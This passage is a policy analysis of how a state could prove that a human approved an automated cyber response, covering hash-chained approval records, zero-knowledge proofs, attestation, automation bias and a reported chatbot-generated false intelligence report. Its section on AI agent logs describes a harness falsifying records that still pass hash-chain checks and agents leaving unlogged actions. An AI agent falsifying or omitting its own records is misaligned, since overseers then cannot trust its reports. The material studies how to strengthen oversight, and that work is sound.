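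Independence is also the proposal's main weakness. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to give their evidence to a body they do not control. Many governments also want to decide for themselves whether to accuse another state. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general who rejected a general duty of notice, said in the same 2018 speech that no law requires a state to publish its evidence. C might prefer to settle the matter quietly with A, and an official finding would make that harder. A body that included governments would be vulnerable to their disputes. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's joint inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, which had blamed the Syrian government.

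The chemical weapons case is nonetheless the best evidence that an international body can say something about who approved an attack. In 2018 member states gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons a team to identify perpetrators. Syria refused to cooperate, but in April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, added that operations of this kind happen only on orders from the top of the armed forces.

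That inference works because air forces do not drop chemical weapons on a junior officer's authority alone, and because the aircraft had pilots. Investigators cannot draw the same inference from two blank disks, so an attribution body could help C show only that A was responsible for the wipe.

### What an approval review would ask for

| Review | Who sits on it | What it may see | What it publishes |
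|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea meetings | Officers of both navies | Whatever each navy brings | Little beyond the fact that it met |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Federal officials and company experts | Whatever agencies and companies volunteer | Full reports |
| Investigation at OpenAI | Three outside researchers | Logs and staff, within agreed questions and dates | A long report, after the company's redactions |

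A review of the wipe would need the third kind's access and, because C is the injured party, a membership somewhat like the first kind's. Civil aviation investigations already combine the two. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aeroplane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer send representatives. The investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days. If the review followed this model, C would lead because the disks are there, and A would send a representative and its records.

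A would not let C's officials read those records, for the same reasons it refuses inspectors. It might accept two investigators whom A and C had chosen together from a list agreed before any incident. The investigators would read the records on A's premises, on A's computers, and give C answers to fixed questions. They should ask for at least the following:

| Request to A | What it would help establish | What outsiders could compare it with |
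|---|---|---|
| The approval record, with proof of who was logged in | That a person approved, and which person | The duty roster, and the officer's own account |
| The request exactly as the officer saw it | Which machines and which effect the officer approved | The machines that went blank |
| The times of the approval and the wipe, with the source of each clock | That approval came first | The hosting firm's network logs |
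| The legal order that gave the officer the power, and past refusals | That the officer could have said no | A's published law |
| Every change to the approval settings in the past year | That the system required approval that night | Nothing |
| The software's instructions and its full log | Whether software chose or added a target | Traces on the firm's machines |
| Earlier warnings, and who decided to keep the system running | Who was responsible if nobody approved the wipe | Warnings that other governments sent |
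| Signed answers from every agency and contractor with similar tools | Whether the response could have come by another route | Other known incidents |

The investigators should interview the officer without a superior in the room and before anyone shows the officer the log. If the officer remembers a different request from the one in the log, the interview has revealed a discrepancy that no document would show.

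The last row is the hardest, because a contractor's signed denial is only a statement. The sampling method from the OpenAI investigation would help. C and other governments could list responses they had discovered and traced to A, and the investigators could look for each one in A's approval records. If one in ten of A's responses bypassed approval and left no record, the chance that all the entries on a list of 20 would appear in the records is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so a complete match would be fairly good evidence against a bypass rate that high. With five entries the chance is 59 per cent, and a match would be very weak evidence. The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover approved and unapproved responses, which is not true if A built a second route to hide things.

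The investigators could publish a short result that marks each claim in A's pledge "established", "contradicted" or "could not determine", with a statement about A's redactions like the one METR negotiated. They should also publish what share of the relevant records they believe they saw, because C may give "established" less weight if they saw 30 per cent than if they saw 90. A month-long review could help B only with its reply to A's next response, if there is one.

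### When A denies the operation

All of this assumes that A admits to the wipe. If A denies it, A will not hand over an approval record or produce an officer for investigators to question.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. Moscow first claimed that the aircraft had flown on towards the sea. On 6 September the United States played the UN Security Council a recording of the fighter pilot reporting that he had destroyed the target, and the Soviet government admitted the shooting the same day. The International Civil Aviation Organization held an inquiry that year without the flight recorders, which Soviet divers had secretly recovered. It finished a second inquiry in 1993, after Boris Yeltsin's government handed over the recorders and the transcripts of the air defence command. The transcripts showed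 a general on the ground ordering the aircraft's destruction.

Other governments could disprove the denial within a week because they had their own evidence of what happened. Only Soviet records could show who gave the order and what he had been told, and those became available only after ten years and a change of government. The wipe in C would probably follow the same pattern, except that C has nothing like the recording of the pilot's voice and may never be able to disprove the denial.

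In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for the orders it had given to warships that sailed past Albania. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events supported. In the same judgment, it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence about mines in Albanian waters because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would be. Under the same approach, C could use indirect evidence to show that A carried out the wipe, but could not treat A's silence as proof that no human approved it.

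A could change this by adding a clause to its pledge that lets other governments treat a response as unapproved if two jointly chosen investigators attribute it to A and A still denies it or refuses a review. The clause would damage A's reputation when A falsely denied a response, and would not harm A when it admitted one. It would also punish A unfairly whenever A had properly approved a response but denied it to protect a source, so the clause should affect only how others judge the pledge and should not license retaliation. A government that expects to deny some of its operations will not sign the clause, so others could take a refusal as a possible sign of that expectation.

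A denial may also be true, if B's intruders wiped the servers, or honestly mistaken, if A's own agents did. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about a break-in, it did not know that its own software was responsible. An innocent A would have a strong reason to let the investigators read its log for the half hour around 02:14. They would find no record of a wipe, but would still have to decide whether the log was complete and unedited.

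## Can tamper-evident records prove approval without exposing the operation?

If A was innocent, it could have removed half of that doubt in advance by publishing a short code computed from each log entry as it went along. Any later edit would then break the match between the log and the codes, and the codes alone would reveal nothing about A's operations. Showing that the log is complete is harder, and cryptography helps much less with that.

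### A sealed record of every shot

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) faced the same problem with weapons that choose their own targets. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign against such weapons. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no option to fire by itself, so they proposed checking particular attacks afterwards.

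Under their proposal, a state would keep a record of each attack. It could include the data the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The operator and commander could carry these codes in physical keys, and the weapon would not work without them. A "glass box", so called because anyone could study its hardware and software, would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time. Any later change to the record would then be detectable, as with the software hashes that inspectors might use.

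Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes, which would be unreadable to a spy. If evidence later suggested that a weapon had fired by itself, the organisation could ask the state for that one record and check it against the hash. A second glass box on the weapon would log the moment of firing, so inspectors could confirm that the command came first.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they aim only for evidence that is hard to forge. In a shorter piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that such records would deter cheating if states combined them with routine inspections and national intelligence.

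Their system requires every remotely operated weapon to be registered and to carry a box. A's response can't meet these requirements, because it can be launched from any computer and the server it erases in C has no box. A would also refuse regular visits to its consoles, for the same reasons it refuses other inspections, but it can send out the hashes without admitting anyone. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin had already proposed fixing secret military declarations this way in 1990, for NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

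### Three entries from the night of the wipe

The method has five steps.

1. When an officer decides, A's system writes an approval record and adds a long random number.
2. It hashes the record and the random number together. The result is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the record's content without revealing it.
3. It hashes the commitment together with the previous entry's chain code, which produces a new chain code.
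4. A publishes the new chain code and keeps the record and the random number secret.
5. A reviewer later asks for an entry. A hands over the record and its random number, and the reviewer repeats the hashing and compares the result with the published code.

Here are three entries, with invented codes of six characters. Real ones usually have 64.

| Time | Secret record | Commitment | Published chain code |
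|---|---|---|---|
| 01:31 | Officer 12 refuses to wipe a mail server in another country | 4f81c2 | 9ad07e |
| 02:05 | Officer 17 approves erasing two named servers in C, after reading that three other companies keep files there | b3601d | 27e5f8 |
| 02:14 | The software reports that it has erased both disks | 0c9e44 | e16b3a |

To prove the approval, A gives the reviewer the second record and its random number. The reviewer hashes them and gets b3601d, then hashes that together with 9ad07e and gets 27e5f8, the code A published that night. The refusal at 01:31 stays secret. If A had since changed "Officer 17 approves" to "Officer 12 approves", or changed the time, the result would not match the published code.

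The random number prevents B, which knows the addresses of its own two servers, from hashing every likely sentence about them until one matches. The chain fixes the order of the entries. A cannot insert an entry between 01:31 and 02:05 without changing every later code, and other governments already have copies of those codes.

A's timetable for publishing codes matters as much as the mathematics, because a code proves only that the record existed when A published it. If A published at the end of each day, an officer could sign at 02:20 and enter the time as 02:05 without detection. If A published immediately but only when an officer made a decision, B could count A's operations. A could avoid both problems by publishing one code every minute, 1,440 a day, most of them sealing a blank entry. An approval signed at 02:05 would then appear in the code for 02:06, eight minutes before the server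 failure recorded in the hosting firm's own logs. An approval signed at 02:20 would first appear in the code for 02:21, seven minutes after the failure.

A can also attach the opened record to the notice it sends at 02:45, so B can check within minutes that A had written the record before the wipe. B then knows that A did not invent the approval afterwards to cover a malfunction, though software, rather than a person, could have written the record at 02:05.

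A can limit what each opening reveals by committing to every field separately. It might show B the time, the approving office and the intended effect, and show the hosting firm's name only to C. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent's log contain an action's purpose, inputs, outputs and approval status, and the chain of delegated authority at the time. Most of these could be separate fields.

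Reviewers also need a fair way to choose which entries to open, since A would prefer to show its best ones. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests a method for nuclear missiles, in which a state makes a cryptographically protected declaration and public random numbers determine which empty silos it must show. A could apply the same rule, as long as the random numbers were published after the codes.

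### Court orders under seal

Judges in the United States approve a great deal of surveillance in secret. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a federal judge can order a technology company to hand over a user's data, and often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the user. One of these judges, Stephen Smith, complained that courts forget many sealed orders, which then stay secret indefinitely. He proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order.

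Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic version. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it, and the date the seal expires, on a public ledger that nobody can edit. An agency that asks a company for data posts a commitment to its request and a proof that the request matches an order. The company posts a commitment and a proof for the data it supplies. When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the judge's commitment.

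They had reason to assume that some agencies would cheat. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under the new system, a forger would need a valid proof, which can't be produced without a matching commitment from a judge.

The design works because a judge and a company outside the agency each see part of what it does. Frankle and colleagues admit that an agency and a company acting together could post nothing, and that no technology can ensure that a log corresponds to real events. A is already in the position of that colluding pair because it both orders the wipe and carries it out. An independent commission like Japan's could fill the judge's role by posting its own commitment to every approval it gives, but an officer in the same cyber centre as the software could not.

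### Proofs about records that stay secret

The agency proves that its request matches an order with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. The prover translates the statement into a large set of equations that the hidden values satisfy only if the statement is true, then produces a short string showing that it knows such values. Frankle and colleagues' system could also prove that a request matched one of the last 1,000 orders without identifying which, so observers could not link an investigation to a judge.

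Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, had already proposed related tools for the American court that hears intelligence cases in secret.

A could use such a proof to show that every "erased" entry in March follows an entry approving the same machines, signed electronically by someone on A's secret list of authorised officers. B could check this every month without anybody opening a record. The amount of computation looks manageable. In the 2018 tests, each proof was 287 bytes long, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce, and took at most about a third of a second to check. A's statement is more complicated, so its proofs would need more computation.

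The setup of the proof system matters to B. Proofs of the kind tested in 2018 rely on secret random values that the organisers must destroy after the setup, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Several parties can generate the values together, and the result is sound if at least one of them destroys its share. If B takes part and destroys its own share, it need not trust A on this point.

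But the proof covers only what the entries contain. Software that has Officer 17's signing key can write an approval that satisfies every equation.

Hardware attestation would let B check that A had not swapped the checkpoint program after an inspection. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which program it is. If A ran its checkpoint there, B could compare the statement with the published code. In the *HANSARD* (2026) design, separate recording programs keep their log-signing keys in the protected area and number every entry, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. The log covers only the channels that these programs watch.

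A also owns the machine, so it has more opportunity to tamper with it than an ordinary attacker would. In October 2025 academics at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor, using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, A could sign a false statement that its computer was running the published code. B would also have to trust the manufacturer, which may be in A's own country. Attestation is therefore useful supporting evidence between allies but weaker evidence between rivals.

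### Testing the logs of AI agents

As AI agents have spread, many people have proposed tamper-evident logs for them, and in 2026 researchers began testing what such logs prove. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program's log and then made the program falsify the log. It left out a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others, and all 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

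The researchers also found gaps that nobody had planted. A widely used program called SWE-agent, run as released, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected certain replies from the model and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. An honest government could therefore keep an incomplete record without knowing it. Careful reading is a poor remedy, because when human readers examined records that the researchers had altered, the majority noticed the change in only 37 per cent of them.

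Checking the program's record against a second one worked much better. The researchers kept their own log outside the program, at the points where it had to call the model or act on the computer, and compared the two. In the test where they had fixed all the rules beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent programs they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program.

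*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why no test of a single log can replace the second log. In its example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email", which is close to A's pledge. The firm's log could be identical whether the claim is true or the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can never safely establish that the claim is true. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because the missing email never had an entry to protect.

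Contradicting the claim is easier, since it takes only one email that certainly went out and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. A might also confuse an approval with a click on "confirm" in the agent's own window, but the only evidence of that click is the agent's report. An approval counts when a separate system records it and ties it to that recipient and that attachment. For the wipe, the equivalent would be an approval that names the two servers and the erasure, kept by a system the response software cannot write to.

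A has no obvious second record-keeper that B would accept. The firm has one in its mail gateway, which a different team runs. A could ask a telecoms company or another ministry to log the traffic leaving its cyber centre, but B may regard either as part of A. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's requests sign a receipt for each one and publish it in encrypted form. The hosting firm in C would be an ideal witness of this kind, but A broke in rather than sending it a request. The firm's network logs are the nearest thing to a receipt.

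Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose that an automated cyber defence system send its log through a one-way channel to storage that the agent cannot rewrite, and they require two people to approve the most disruptive actions. They tested the framework only on invented scenarios, and it permits some high-impact actions under pre-authorisation, so even a perfect log could record many actions that A's pledge does not allow.

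### The responses that A leaves out

An incident review can test A's records for omissions by looking up each response that outsiders have independently discovered. If A leaves out 10 per cent of its responses, a list of 20 discovered responses has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one that is missing from the records. The table gives other cases.

| Share of responses A leaves out | Chance of finding a gap if the reviewer learns of 5 | If the reviewer learns of 20 | If the reviewer learns of 50 |
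|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

So the test is good at catching a state that hides responses often, but a state that hides one in a hundred would probably pass even 50 checks. Outsiders may also need a long time to learn of 20 responses. If they discover one in five, A must carry out about 100 first.

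The 88 per cent figure depends on several assumptions, most importantly that A admits the 20 responses are its own. A knows which ones it left out. If the list contains two of them, A can accept the other 18 and deny those two, and the reviewer will find 18 matches out of 18. The chance of catching A then falls to zero, unless somebody can prove A's authorship without its help. If investigators could do that for one in four of the missing responses, the chance would be 1 − 0.975^20, or 40 per cent.

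If A's admission is no longer needed, a complete record can appear to have a gap, because investigators may blame A for a response it did not make. If they do so for one response in twenty, a list of 20 will contain at least one such mistake 64 per cent of the time. A could fairly object that it has no approval to produce because the response was not its own.

The chance of finding a gap also falls if A hides the missing responses more carefully than the rest. If they were a third as likely to be discovered, they would make up about 3.6 per cent of the discovered responses, and the chance of finding a gap among 20 would be 52 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one discovery does not affect the next, as in a random draw from a very large number of responses. The chance is higher when the total is small. If A had carried out only 40 responses and left out four, a random 20 would include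 at least one of the four 95 per cent of the time.

A missing entry proves that A's record is incomplete, and A should have to explain the gap. It doesn't prove that nobody approved the response, because the officer may have approved it while the logging system was down.

Web browsers have dealt with a similar problem by making logging a requirement. After intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false security certificates in 2011, engineers at Google designed public logs for certificates, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging. An unlogged certificate is therefore nearly useless, so nobody needs to search for missing entries. A's checkpoint could likewise block a wipe until an outside ledger had confirmed receipt of the approval's code. But A can erase the server in C without showing it any such proof, so a tool that avoids the checkpoint still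 works.

The software could also leave the approval's commitment on the erased disk, so the hosting firm would know which entry to ask for. If B's intruders tried to frame A by copying an old commitment onto a machine they had wiped themselves, the opened record would list different machines.

Arms control offers a way to make omission riskier. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) propose that a state divide its territory into a grid and commit to a statement about every point, including the empty ones. The commitments form a tree of hashes, so the state can open one point without revealing the rest. An inspector who finds a weapons site at a point declared empty can prove the declaration false. They apply the method to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea, which could commit to everything at the start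 and reveal it gradually as talks advance.

A could do the same each day for internet addresses instead of map points. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, which fit in a tree of 32 levels, so opening one address takes 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. When C's hosting firm finds its disks blank, investigators ask A to open the two addresses for that date. For each one, A must reveal either an approval or the words "no action", and it can no longer change which. If A wiped the disks but recorded "no action", it has made a specific false statement about those servers, whereas without the tree it could have left out the wipe and later called the omission an oversight. Investigators would still need evidence that A did it. Only investigators should be allowed to ask, because B could otherwise ask about all of its own machines and learn which ones A had touched.

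### Who holds the record

The pledging state should keep the records and give everyone else the codes computed from them. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening tool, explains that a chain held only by its owner proves little. Whoever controls the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the later codes, or cut off the end, since the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either change, an outsider needs the latest code and the number of entries.

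Because the codes reveal nothing, A can give them to its rivals. This takes little technology. Since 1995, the American company Surety has made changes to its customers' digital records detectable by printing a hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times* every week. To change a record undetected, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. Governments that receive A's codes should also compare them with one another, in case A shows B one chain and C another.

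Even with a public ledger, somebody has to decide whether C's request to open an entry is justified and whether A's blacked-out fields hide anything relevant. *Smart treaties* (2025), which examines proposals to enforce treaties automatically with cryptocurrency technology, concludes that a trusted third party still has to arbitrate.

Because A controls the records, it can also lose them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that makes old contents unreadable but keeps their hashes, so that the chain can still be verified. This protects privacy, but if A did the same, a reviewer could verify the chain without anyone being able to read the records. A could deposit an encrypted backup and split the key between its own oversight commission and two neutral governments, so that any two of the three could read a record together. A would probably object that the two foreign governments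 could then read records without its consent. A simpler rule would count every entry that A cannot open as missing.

### Stolen keys and false entries

If B's intruders stole Officer 17's signing key, they could approve a wipe in the officer's name, and A's record would contain a valid approval for an attack that nobody in A had ordered. The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service showed that even well-defended organisations can lose signing keys. Kang and colleagues require a second officer's key for the most disruptive actions, so a thief would have to steal both.

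A dishonest government could also invent a theft. If a wipe turned out badly, A could claim that someone had stolen its key the month before and disown the approval. In a related trick, a thief backdates a signature to a time before the owner noticed the loss. Figuera deals with this by relying on the public log's clock instead of the time written on the document. Applied to A, this rule would count every approval as A's until the minute A publishes notice of the theft. This is sometimes unfair to A, but it gives A a strong reason to report stolen keys quickly.

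False entries are harder to exclude. A could seal an approval and a refusal of the same proposal in different minutes, and later open whichever suited it. Reviewers can counter this by opening the entries before and after the one A offers, including the supposedly blank ones. That check would not catch a single, consistent, false approval written by A's software. The 2013 proposal relied partly on video of the operator's hands, which would have been difficult to fake quickly at the time. Software can now generate such a video in minutes, and a hash would show only that A had not changed the video since hashing it.

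A thorough reviewer would therefore compare the entry with evidence that the response software could not have produced, such as the building's door records, the telephone call that woke the officer, and the officer's account in an interview. If all of it agreed, C could be fairly confident that Officer 17 was at the console at 02:05 and pressed the key. But the codes would also match if the officer had pressed it without reading the request.

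## How much human judgement does a recorded approval contain?

Officer 17 could approve every request within two seconds without breaking the draft pledge. Clause 3 requires State A to give the official an assessment before the decision, but it cannot make the official read it. How likely officials are to approve without reading the assessment depends on how people behave when a machine proposes an action and they only have to agree.

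### How often people agree with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to ignore an aid that deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft with a decision aid. They described the aid as either a human or an AI, with more or less testing and training.

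People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Respondents' decisions also depended on how competent the aid sounded, for both human and AI aids. A may therefore weaken the check its officers provide if it tells them that the response system is extremely accurate.

The respondents were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn reply that junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the respondents. That is plausible for recognising an aircraft, but less so for an officer who has trained for months to question one particular system.

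AI coding agents ask permission before they run commands or change files, much as A's system would ask before a wipe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a 93 per cent approval rate for these requests among users of Anthropic's Claude Code. In its own survey of software practitioners, 47.7 per cent believed they read the requests carefully. One participant said there was no way to go through them all.

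Many users stop reviewing each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, for example, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the file. Similarly, an officer asked to approve "neutralise hostile node 2" can't tell from those words what the operation will do.

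*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, rather than simply becoming careless. This may be a sensible way to write software, where a user can usually undo a mistake. The same practice would break A's pledge, because a wipe is over before anyone can interrupt it.

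The 93 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose A's system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are mistakes. A careful officer who refuses 45 of the mistakes and 25 sound proposals approves 93 per cent. An officer who refuses 70 proposals at random has the same approval rate but stops only three or four mistakes on average.

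### Seconds at an air defence console

Armed forces have worked with automated proposals for decades, mostly in air defence. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, notes that 89 states operate such systems. Designers automated more and more tasks because people were too slow to stop low-flying missiles. Operators were left with little to do until a decision came, and then often had only a couple of seconds to make it, using a system too complicated for them to follow. Bode concludes that a person still authorises the attack, but the quality of their control suffers.

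Her analysis rests on the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cases fit automation bias best. American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to faults in the system's tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

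In the 1988 case, by contrast, the crew would have done better to trust the machine. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In both cases, people had to judge an ambiguous track in very little time.

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark large numbers of suspected militants in Gaza as targets. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew that about one in ten was wrongly marked. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the report is accurate, a human approved every strike, but the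 approvals added very little human judgement.

People do sometimes reject a machine's warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He relied on knowledge that the warning did not contain. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

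### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a case in which the approving officials had wrong information. That spring, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

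According to the account relayed in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Officials discovered the error only when they examined the report closely, shortly before the planned boarding, with aircraft already in the air.

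So people made every decision. An analyst chose to circulate the report, commanders chose to prepare a boarding, and other officials chose to check the original data and stop the operation. It is unclear from the published accounts who ordered the preparations or whether anyone had given a final order to board. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that there is also no public information on what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners.

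The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of CNN's four anonymous sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and others confirmed the aircraft. One source said the report "almost started a war", a claim outsiders cannot confirm. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material they released does not independently establish the failure.

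For A's pledge, the document's format matters more than the use of a chatbot, because commanders received a document that looked like the ones they were used to trusting. On the night of the wipe, software might compile the assessment for Officer 17 and wrongly report that nobody else used the two servers in C. The officer could read and consider it carefully and still approve the destruction of three companies' files. Clause 3 would be stronger if it required the assessment to mark which statements came from software and which of those a person had checked against the source.

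The episode also supports keeping people involved, since somebody did check. But the check took place during preparations long enough for crews to assemble and aircraft to take off, whereas A's officer had minutes. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that some intelligence officials felt pressure to produce reports faster because AI had made it possible. Even a careful officer can contribute less when the analysts earlier in the chain are rushed.

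### Rules written in advance

If there is no time for judgement during an attack, a state can try to exercise it beforehand. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023) built a system for this called REGARD. It applies rules of engagement, like those that tell troops when they may use force, to software that defends a network. REGARD sits between the part that plans a response and the part that carries it out. For each proposed action, it checks who or what proposed it, what kind of action it is (such as reading, changing or deleting something) and what it would affect. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

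The rules must specify which actions software may take alone, which need an operator's confirmation, and which it must never take. A could write one rule that allows redirecting a botnet's traffic and another that forbids deleting anything on a foreign machine, as clause 4 of the draft pledge requires. The second rule also contains human judgement, and operator fatigue during an attack at two in the morning does not weaken it.

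Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrated REGARD on a web system and on a network management system, where the defender owns the machines. They say rules affecting foreign networks need to be explicitly defined and closely examined before deployment. They also warn that an attacker may provoke a response to test what the system will do. A rule with a fixed trigger is vulnerable to this. If B learned that A's software disables any foreign server that sends commands to a substation, B could send such commands from a server belonging to a hospital in C.

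The notation for a REGARD rule has fields for an identifier, a source, an action, a scope and a decision. It has no field for who approved the rule or when it expires, and both matter in judging whether last year's rule still counts as approval.

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, he inherited an arrangement that was in force in his name but that he had not approved. Eisenhower had authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, including when they could not reach the president. Within days of the inauguration, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed.

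A rule about cyber responses can go out of date while the minister who approved it is still in office. Suppose the minister approved a rule a year ago that allows attacks on foreign servers that send commands to substations. If the company that maintains the substations' transformers then moves its service to a server abroad, its ordinary commands will fit the rule, although the minister never imagined attacking a contractor. A software update that broadens what the system recognises as a command can also bring in targets the minister never considered.

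Even approval for named machines goes out of date quickly. An officer might approve wiping the two servers in C if they send another command. The hosting firm rents them out by the month, so five weeks later somebody else could be renting them. An approval that names targets should therefore last hours or days. A rule for redirecting traffic does much less harm if it is wrong, so it could last for months, provided it lapses when the software changes or the approving official leaves.

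Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, defends autonomous responses on similar conditions. He argues that states need their speed, and that other governments should tolerate some excess harm if the responding state took feasible precautions. That state should map the adversary's networks beforehand, use a second system to monitor the autonomous one, help to repair damage afterwards, and regularly review how its software performs in the field. In his view, a state that did this could act lawfully without a person approving any particular response. But the review he asks for also keeps an old rule connected to a living person's judgement. If nobody has looked at the rule since it was written, the minister can say only that it seemed reasonable then.

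### What players do when they expect to lose control

Eisenhower delegated partly because he feared that an attack would cut him off from his forces. Wargames suggest that the same fear still pushes people towards automation. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game in which 580 players, divided into teams, acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. They varied whether a team's own nuclear command systems were vulnerable to cyberattack, and whether the team could hack into the adversary's.

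Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams with access to the adversary's systems were the greater danger, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its forces. But vulnerability did, as a secondary effect, encourage teams to delegate decisions in advance or automate them.

These were nuclear decisions in an invented crisis, and players who hand control to a machine in a game do not face the consequences. But the same logic applies to cyber responses. B could attack A's approval desk by jamming its telephones or locking its officers out of their accounts. A would then have to choose between losing the ability to respond and letting the software respond alone. Letting the software respond alone could also cause unintended escalation, as the speed of autonomous systems did in a 2020 RAND wargame.

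The draft pledge does not cover this case. It could allow the software to act only on A's own networks and under the public annex when it cannot reach an authorised officer. A would then be unable to use its wipe in the worst crisis, which is probably when its leaders would most want to break the promise.

### What an outsider could see of the officer's judgement

An approval reflects human judgement if the officer had time to consider it, saw accurate information and could have said no. Some of these conditions are much easier to observe than others.

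| Marker | What A would need | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes to decide, and few enough requests to use them | The interval between attack and response, which is the longest the officer can have had |
| Information shown | The machines, the effect, the other users and the doubts, with sources | Nothing, unless a review opens the record |
| Power to refuse | Legal authority, no penalty for refusing, and software that does nothing without a yes | The published law, but not pressure from superiors |
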